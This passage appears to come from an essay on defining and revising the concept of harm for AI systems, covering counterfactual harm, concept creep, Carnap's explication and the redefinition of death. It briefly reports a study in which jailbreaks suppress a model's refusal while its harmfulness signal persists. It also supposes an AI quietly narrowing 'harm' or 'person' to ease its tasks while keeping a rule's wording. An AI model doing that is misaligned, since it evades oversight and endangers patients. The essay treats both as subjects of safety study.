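To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximize u − λh, where u is utility, h is harm and λ sets the weight on harm. With survival worth 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. They also applied the penalty to a published model of patients' responses to different doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. Their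 calculation assumes that a patient's random variation would have been the same at any dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. A model in which it varied independently between doses would fit the results at each dose equally well but imply more harm.

### Why a learned reward can miss harm

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Ordinary reward functions are factual, and they argue that reward models learned from human feedback are too. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in the environment after which pursuing it leads to needless harm, meaning that another action would have done less harm without reducing utility. The theorem requires only that a person's utility depends to some degree on outcomes as well as on the action.

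Suppose a red drug and a blue drug save the same share of patients, and this share is the same in two hospitals. The red drug harms more people than the blue one in the first hospital and fewer in the second. A factual objective depends only on the survival rates, so it ranks the drugs the same way in both hospitals. In at least one hospital, it therefore ranks the more harmful drug above the other or equal to it. Retraining the agent there would not help, because the new data would match the old.

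The theorem shows that such an environment exists, but it doesn't show that such environments are common. A reward model for a language model may also read an explanation of how a drug works, which gives it more information than outcomes do. The proposed remedy also has a weakness, because an agent that penalizes harm needs the right causal model, and the trial can't supply it. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without one could use the largest amount of harm compatible with the data. When patients either survive or die, this maximum is the smaller of the share who would survive without treatment and the share who die with it. It is 20% for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so an agent using it couldn't make the distinction that the definition of harm was meant to capture.

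### Harm as causing less than a person could expect

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if taking it instead of some alternative caused her to get that outcome instead of a better one. They use Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, under which we work out what the alternative would have led to while holding some other facts as they actually were.

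This resolves the Batman case once the causal model has enough detail. In a model with variables only for the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, there is no harm, because Batman dies either way. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the heart attack killed him and another for whether the cannonball did. The cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The finer model makes the same prediction about whether Batman dies but changes the verdict from no harm to harm.

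Adding an option to the causal model can also change the verdict about harm. A driverless car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely. Beckers and colleagues say that the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. Bob and the manufacturer can therefore agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the car strictly harmed him.

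In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where d is the default utility, u′ the utility of the better outcome and u the utility of the actual one. Suppose a waiter can expect a tip of $20, but his customer has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. If each dollar is worth 0.01, the harm is min(0.20, 0.05) − 0.01, or 0.04. The paper also calculates the harm of the two treatments:

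| | Patients who survive | Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues count every death from treatment 2 as harm, because the allergic reaction killed the patient before the disease could. Treatment 1 harms the 16% who die after it but would have survived treatment 2. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment harms the 46% of patients who die but would have survived at least one of the treatments.

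They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. That is true of an agent that only minimizes harm. An agent with the harm penalty would score leaving patients untreated at 0.5, so it would still choose treatment 2 unless λ was above 3. Richens and colleagues reply that in medicine a drug is called harmful when patients do worse with it than without it, and less effective when another drug would have helped more. This seems closer to ordinary usage. Under the other definition, treatment 1 would have harmed nobody until someone invented treatment 2, and would then have begun to harm 16% of its patients even though its effects on them had not changed.

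Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample to the definition from Beckers and colleagues. A soldier is drowning within range of two snipers. One will shoot him if his officer swims out to rescue him, and the other will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition the officer harmed the soldier.

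To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues count only some of the causal paths from an action to its result. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob from a distance because Eve is about to torture him to death. People tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice didn't, yet the two cases have identical causal models. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues ignore the prevented theft but count the prevented torture. An AI that carried its concept of harm into a new ontology by matching causal structure alone, as de Blanc's method did for the corridor, would have to judge both cases the same way.

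Both definitions also leave the default to the user. A waiter in the United States depends on tips and nearly always gets one, so a customer who leaves nothing arguably harms him, while in much of Europe the same customer would only be ungenerous. The causal model is the same in both places. *Quantifying Harm* has a medical version, in which a drug keeps a patient stable at half of full health and an operation would probably cure her but might kill her. The operation is less harmful if the default is full health, but the drug is less harmful if she has grown used to life on it and half health becomes the default. Even a perfect causal model would not show which default is right. An AI that learned its defaults from cases where everyone expected the same thing could apply them confidently where people expect something else.

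An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* describes a more recent dispute over whether doctors should consider counterfactual harm at all. In its account, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl also want to consider the shares of patients whom treatment would save and kill, and seem to favour treating only if the first share is more than 1 + λ times the second. Suppose a drug raises survival from 50% to 60%. The share it kills could be anything from 0 to 40%, and the share it saves is always ten percentage points higher. With λ at 0.5, the drug passes the stricter rule only if it kills fewer than 20% of patients, even though a trial would look the same either way. The standard rule doesn't depend on such unobservable facts, but it treats a useless drug and a drug that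 kills half its patients as equals whenever their survival rates match.

### New victims and new injuries

People also revise their concept of harm when their causal model hasn't changed. They may recognize new victims, such as animals or future generations, or new kinds of injury, such as lasting psychological damage. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argues that psychology's concepts for the negative side of life have been expanding in this way, and discusses abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept expands horizontally when it takes in a different kind of thing, as "bullying" did when people began to apply it to adults at work as well as children at school. It expands vertically when it takes in milder cases of the same thing. These six concepts illustrate a trend but can't show how common it is, since other concepts may have shrunk or stayed the same.

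The formula from *Quantifying Harm* helps separate the two directions. Horizontal expansion adds something new to the outcomes that affect utility. Vertical expansion can happen with the same outcomes if the default rises. Suppose an office worker's well-being is 0.8 because her colleagues mock her, and would otherwise be 1. The mockery does her no harm if the default is 0.5, but it does her a harm of 0.1 if the default rises to 0.9, even though nothing about the office has changed.

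One can see this as progress. The worker may have been unhappy all along, in which case the old default only reflected how little people expected of a workplace. People once had to put up with many injuries that now seem obvious. Discoveries can also justify an expansion. If psychologists learn that years of mockery often lead to depression, anyone who already cared about depression has a reason to count mockery as harmful, and the underlying value hasn't changed.

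Expanding the concept of harm can also seem to dilute it. Haslam accepts that such changes are inevitable and often well motivated, but he warns that they can turn everyday experience into pathology and encourage people to see themselves as virtuous but powerless victims. A broader concept also gives less information about each case. If "trauma" includes both torture and an unpleasant meeting, a doctor can no longer tell from the word how urgently someone needs help. A rule against ever causing harm would become impossible to follow, and people might then ignore it even in serious cases.

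People who used the narrower concept would probably accept the wider one if the expansion rested on a discovery about depression. It is harder to say whether they would accept it if only the threshold had moved. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose differently in high-value and low-value settings, even though the odds and payoffs were identical, and suggest that the setting may have changed what people took as their default. If so, part of the vertical expansion may result from life getting better. That wouldn't make it a mistake, because a person in a rich country can reasonably expect more than her great-grandparents did. But an AI that took its threshold from current usage would follow every such shift, with or without good reason, and an AI with a fixed threshold would follow none of them.

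### Harmfulness inside language models

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the language models it studied represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, a model could in principle have represented "harmful" only as "a request I should refuse". The models in the study mainly encode harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction, and mainly encode refusal at a position after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppress the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's internal assessment that the request is harmful. The study uses this finding to build a safeguard that reads the assessment directly rather than relying on whether the model refuses.

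This resembles the agent whose diamond shard stayed intact while a game shard controlled its behavior. It also means that a change in what a model refuses is poor evidence that its representation of harm has changed. Developers who widen their rules to cover a new kind of injury might get the refusals they want from a model whose representation of harm still excludes that injury.

The direction for harmfulness also varies between categories of risk. The models may have learned several related concepts instead of one, which would fit Bradley's description of the human notion of harm as a jumble. But some of the variation may come from the topic, since requests about weapons and requests about fraud use different words.

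Harmfulness in this sense is a property of requests, and it differs from counterfactual harm. A request for help running the drug trial would read the same whether model A or model B was true. A safeguard could therefore recognize dangerous kinds of request perfectly without detecting whether the drug was killing anyone.

The evidence on how these representations change between versions of a model comes mostly from probes. In Tsatsos's study, old probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models than on the base models, probably because a fixed threshold was applied to a representation that had moved. The alarms alone would look much like vertical concept creep, in which milder and milder cases count as unsafe, but they don't show that any model's concept of harm had become stricter.

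## Revising a concept on purpose: Carnap's explication and conceptual engineering

The concepts of bullying and trauma that Haslam studied expanded without anyone planning it. People also change concepts deliberately, and Carnap described a method for this, which he called explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the original, inexact concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Philosophers now usually discuss explication as one kind of conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing concepts and deliberately changing them. Rebinding a goal also replaces an old concept with a new one, so we can use Carnap's method as a standard for judging how well an agent does it.

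### Fish and warmth

Carnap's best-known example is the concept of fish. As *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) retells it, the everyday word once covered roughly all marine life, including whales, dolphins and seals. Biologists replaced it with a concept Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which leaves those animals out.

Carnap set four requirements for an explicatum. It must be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most of the same cases, though he permitted considerable differences. It must be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it appears in many general laws. It should also be simple, but simplicity matters only when two candidates do about equally well on the other three. *Piscis* is somewhat less similar to the old concept of fish but much more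 fruitful, because cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates have far more in common than things that live in the sea.

His other example goes from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees. A thermometer can distinguish two rooms that feel the same, and physicists can state laws about temperature that they could not have stated about warmth. But temperature doesn't always match how warm something feels. In winter an iron railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, so someone who used a thermometer to choose comfortable seats would choose badly.

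Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, weakens one of Carnap's requirements by asking only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one. *Piscis* may be just as vague as *fish*, and biologists prefer it because of which animals it includes. He adds that the new concept need not replace the old one everywhere, since fishmongers can keep using *fish*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, no explicatum is the correct one, and several can coexist. Carnap found two concepts behind the word "probability". One is how often something happens in the long run, such as a die landing on six, and the other is how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis.

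### Brun's procedure

Brun turns Carnap's remarks into a four-step procedure and applies it to Friedrich Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. The first step is to identify the task. Mineralogists want to rank minerals by how well they resist scratching, not bending or breaking, so that samples are easy to identify.

Next they set the conditions that any answer must meet. Diamond must count as harder than most other minerals, and talc must not count as hard at all. If x is harder than y and y is harder than z, then x must be harder than z. The concept should cover every mineral, even if that makes it somewhat less precise.

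People propose a definition only after this. In this case, x is harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. The last step is to check the definition against the conditions. It does well, except that some minerals resist scratching better on one face or in one direction than in another. Brun emphasizes that people often have to return to an earlier step, and that the check takes judgement because no formula determines how much similarity to give up for fruitfulness.

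The order is useful because people judge cases before they have a definition to defend. Designers who define a person by planning, empathy and language would have to decide whether chimpanzees are clearly persons, clearly not persons or an open question before choosing how much weight to give each trait.

### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. He accepted new concepts for use in science, but objected to replacing concepts that are also used outside it, such as knowledge or justice, because they serve purposes that a scientific replacement doesn't.

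Carnap replied that everyday and scientific concepts lie on a continuum, and that people often deceive themselves when they think they know how to use an everyday one. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, side with Strawson. They say that our concept of personal identity gives no answer in Parfit's case of a person who splits in two, and that this is no defect as long as the concept suits our needs in our present environment. That seems right for now, but if voters could copy themselves, a country would need an answer to run its elections.

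One later reply to Strawson appeals to a concept's function. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, argues that a social concept can change what it covers and still be the same concept if its function continues. "Family" now includes more kinds of household than it did in 1950, but people still use it to keep track of who raises children together, shares money and passes on property. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, answers that the function can be described more narrowly. Perhaps people used the old concept to keep track of domestic life under a legal system built around heterosexual marriage. In that case its function has changed, and neither usage nor law shows which description is right.

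Herman Cappelen instead thinks the topic can stay the same when meanings differ. If two people say that Serena is strong, one comparing her with other tennis players and the other with celebrities, we can report that they said the same thing. Belleri tests this on torture. The United Nations definition includes severe suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. A 2002 United States Justice Department document required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. Reports using the two definitions would agree that a prisoner was tortured if his organs failed, but would contradict each other if he suffered severely without organ failure. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) accept that what counts as the same topic depends on the context, because inquirers have several reasons to care about continuity and weigh them differently.

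Belleri's own answer is to accept that the subject may change. For example, starting in 1992, astronomers found that Pluto belonged to a belt of similar objects, and in 2005 they announced one, Eris, that they thought was larger than Pluto. They voted on a new definition of "planet" in 2006 rather than admit dozens of new planets. They had been prepared to revise the word when they asked what a planet was, so the revision didn't interrupt their inquiry. The aim of answering that question held the inquiry together. This answer has limits, because someone who asks whether phlogiston is toxic has to drop the question after learning that there is no phlogiston.

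This answer works better for planets than for torture. Nobody relied on Pluto's status for protection, but a prisoner relies on the ban on torture, and an interrogator who adopts the narrower definition can still claim to obey the ban. Despite Belleri's objection, the appeal to function is the most useful reply for a value, because it makes people ask what and whom the concept was protecting.

### Moral reasons for a revision, and control over meaning

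Haslanger distinguishes learning more about what a concept already covers from changing what it covers. Discovering that poverty takes different forms in old age and in childhood is an example of the first. She gives several kinds of reason for the second. Changing what "race" covers, so that it is no longer purely biological, can reveal truths about injustice. "Lunch" became a more convenient concept once it stopped meaning a light meal at any hour. People had moral reasons to extend legal marriage to same-sex couples. In Carnap's terms, she allows a concept to be fruitful for justice as well as for science.

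It can be hard to tell which kind of change a surprise calls for. Haslanger imagines a visitor to Amsterdam whose phone directs her to a coffee shop that turns out to sell marijuana. Either the map is wrong or she has found a kind of coffee shop she hadn't imagined. The woman with the stove was in the same position when she bought the infrared panel.

Cappelen doubts that anyone can make such revisions on purpose. In *Fixing Language* (2018) he argues that the facts that give a word its meaning are mostly unknowable and out of our control, since they include past use, which nobody can change. On this view the astronomers didn't change the meaning of "planet" simply by voting, and if it did change as they wished, that was partly luck. *Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020) rejects the claim that the workings of meaning are so hidden, and argues that Cappelen's most radical conclusions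 lose their support without it. *Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026) raises a different objection to conceptual engineering, that people keep concepts going by constantly using, teaching and disputing them, so nobody can stand outside this activity and design one.

Cappelen's view is partly reassuring for AI. If the meaning of "harm" depends on how a whole community has used the word, an AI that privately adopts a new definition starts misapplying its instructions without changing what they mean, and its developers can point out the mistake.

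### How death was redefined

The redefinition of death shows how these arguments apply when lives depend on the concept. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the heart, lungs and brain nearly always failed within minutes of one another, so doctors had no need to ask which failure was death. Mechanical ventilators then could keep oxygen flowing to the heart of a patient whose brain had been destroyed, so the chest still rose and fell and the skin stayed warm. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that people often revise concepts to adapt them to new technology rather than to correct a defect. This description fits the redefinition of death, because nothing had been wrong with the old concept before the ventilator.

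In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Doctors were to check that the patient showed no response, movement or reflexes and did not try to breathe with the ventilator off, rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests a day later. The committee argued that patients with a beating heart and no prospect of recovery were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Christiaan Barnard had performed the first human heart transplant eight months earlier.

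Kansas passed the first American statute on brain death in 1970. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1981 that most states have adopted in some form, recognizes two ways of being dead. One is the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, and the other is the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Here is how the revision does on Carnap's requirements:

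| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity | High for deaths without a ventilator, which it classifies as before. It reclassifies some warm bodies with a heartbeat. |
| Exactness | Better at the bedside, where doctors have explicit tests. Worse on paper, because the tests don't check all functions of the brain. |
| Fruitfulness | High for transplants and for decisions to stop treatment. Low for biology, which gained no new laws. |
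| Simplicity | Lower, since there are now two criteria. |

The gap between the tests and the statute has caused much of the recent dispute. In some patients who pass every test for brain death, the hypothalamus still helps to regulate the body's salt and water, yet doctors generally declare these patients dead. The word "irreversible" is also a problem. Surgeons may remove organs a few minutes after a donor's heart stops, when someone could perhaps still restart it but nobody will try. Some doctors therefore wanted the law to say "permanent" instead. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, began work on a revision in 2021 and suspended it in 2023 because its members and advisers could not agree.

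Several groups made the decision at different stages. The Harvard committee was mostly doctors, including a pioneering transplant surgeon, along with a lawyer, a theologian and a historian. It had expertise but couldn't bind anyone. Legislatures made the definition binding and left the choice of tests to accepted medical standards. New Jersey lets people refuse a declaration of brain death on religious grounds. Japan's 1997 law treated brain death as death only for patients who had agreed to donate organs, so the same body could be legally dead in one place and alive in another.

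The committee could have left the concept of death alone and proposed changing the rules, so that doctors could switch off ventilators for patients who were still alive and dying patients could donate their hearts. Some bioethicists still prefer this approach. Revising the concept was easier to accept because the rule against taking a living person's heart kept its wording, even though the cases it covered changed. That is also a reason for suspicion, because an AI that must never kill a person could keep the wording of its rule and revise "person" to change which cases the rule covers.

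### Conceptual engineering in AI research

Philosophers have recently started to describe machine learning in these terms. Grote and Huang (2026), in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, discuss Köhler's (2025) argument that data scientists are doing conceptual engineering when they choose a target variable, the quantity that a system learns to predict. They also discuss a proposal by Rudolph and colleagues (2025) that conceptual engineering should guide the human feedback that developers use to reduce bias in language models. Grote and Huang add that a revised concept has to be something a computer can measure, and the most desirable revision may not be. For example, "worse off than the patient could reasonably expect" may be a better definition of harm than "back in hospital within 30 days", but the hospital's database contains only the second.

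Language models can also help revise concepts. In *Conceptual Engineering Using Large Language Models* (2023), Bradley Allen asked a model to classify entries from the database Wikidata using a proposed definition and to explain its verdicts. He tried this with the astronomers' definition of a planet and Haslanger's definition of a woman, and found that the explanations helped expose problems in the definitions or the data. This method would speed up Brun's last step. The second step, deciding which verdicts a definition ought to give, is harder to delegate because a model trained on existing usage will tend to reproduce it.

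A revised definition also has to take effect inside the network. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, observes that researchers find concepts in language models after training, with no guarantee that the concepts are stable or match human ones, and calls for architectures that represent concepts explicitly. Developers could then replace a definition and know that the model was using the new one. But AIXI-atomic also had an explicit, stable concept of carbon, and it became useless once the agent needed to know about nuclei. Developers would therefore also need to design a procedure for revising the concepts.

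Developers already define some value terms in writing. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic gives words like "good" and "ethical" no special definition and relies on their ordinary meanings. It is more specific about being "broadly safe", which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period. Its standard of honesty is stricter than most people's and rules out even a white lie about liking a present. Relying on the ordinary meaning of "ethical" is sensible where people agree, but it leaves the model to settle new cases by whatever it learned in training. People outside the company can at least read the revised standard of honesty and object to it.

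### An AI that revises "person" or "harm"

Suppose a hospital's AI finds its concept of harm too vague and looks for a better one. It can judge how fruitful a new concept is only relative to a purpose. If the purpose is to forecast how many beds the hospital will need, "a treatment harmed a patient if it brought the patient back within 30 days" could be an excellent explicatum. Now suppose a drug injures 100 patients, of whom 60 return, 30 suffer at home and ten die there. Under the new concept, only the 60 who returned were harmed, so all ten deaths are left out. The concept is still just as useful for predicting admissions, but it would be disastrous for protecting patients. Most of a network's world model comes from training on prediction, so its concepts are most likely to be fruitful for prediction.

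Brun's procedure would help here, because someone would have to write down "protect patients" as the purpose and "a patient whom the drug kills" as a clear case before the AI proposed anything. It protects less well against a long series of small changes. Suppose injuries are spread evenly over a severity scale from 0 to 100, and only those of 80 or more count as harm. Each revision lowers the threshold by five points, which changes only 5% of the verdicts, so each new concept is very similar to the previous one. After 15 revisions the threshold is 5, and the concept agrees with the original in only 25% of cases.

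The definition of death may be changing in the same way. In a 2025 *New York Times* essay, the heart specialists Sandeep Jauhar, Snehal Patel and Deane Smith proposed extending the definition of brain death to include irreversibly comatose patients on life support, partly because donor organs are scarce. This would be a small change to current law, but a doctor in 1950 would have considered many of these patients plainly alive.

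One remedy is to compare each revision with the original concept as well as with the latest one. Brun (2017) splits the similarity requirement into two criteria, one of which requires the new concepts to stay sufficiently similar to the ones people started with. But a strict limit on total change would have blocked some of the best revisions in history, such as the extension of legal personhood to people who had been enslaved. It would be better to have the AI stop and ask for permission when a revision would reach the limit. If the limit were a change in 25% of the original verdicts, the hospital's AI could make five of its revisions and would need permission for the sixth.

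Permission has to come from someone with the authority to give it. The AI is a poor judge of its own proposal, particularly if a narrower concept of harm would make its other tasks easier, and the developers may have a similar interest. The Harvard committee had more authority to write the tests than to decide that people who met them were dead, because the first question was medical and the second affected everyone. Similarly, doctors could approve an AI's discovery that mockery leads to depression, but a new limit on how much mockery people should tolerate would need the agreement of people who might be mocked.

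Automatic rebinding involves the same choices without any of these steps. De Blanc's procedure for the corridor has a precise test of similarity, but nobody states what the goal was for or lists the verdicts it should preserve. The agent whose goal was the second square from the left therefore gave the new third square about half the full value. Under Brun's procedure, its programmer would first have had to say whether that square should count. The programmer might have found this difficult, but would have been aware of the question.

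Nobody could apply such a procedure to every step of gradient descent. Developers could instead keep a fixed list of cases, some clear and some deliberately left open, and compare the network's verdicts on them after each round of training. If a verdict on a clear case changed, they would have to approve the change or correct it. If the network became confident about an open case on which it had been undecided, such as the deletion of a day-old copy, they would know that training had settled a question they had left open.
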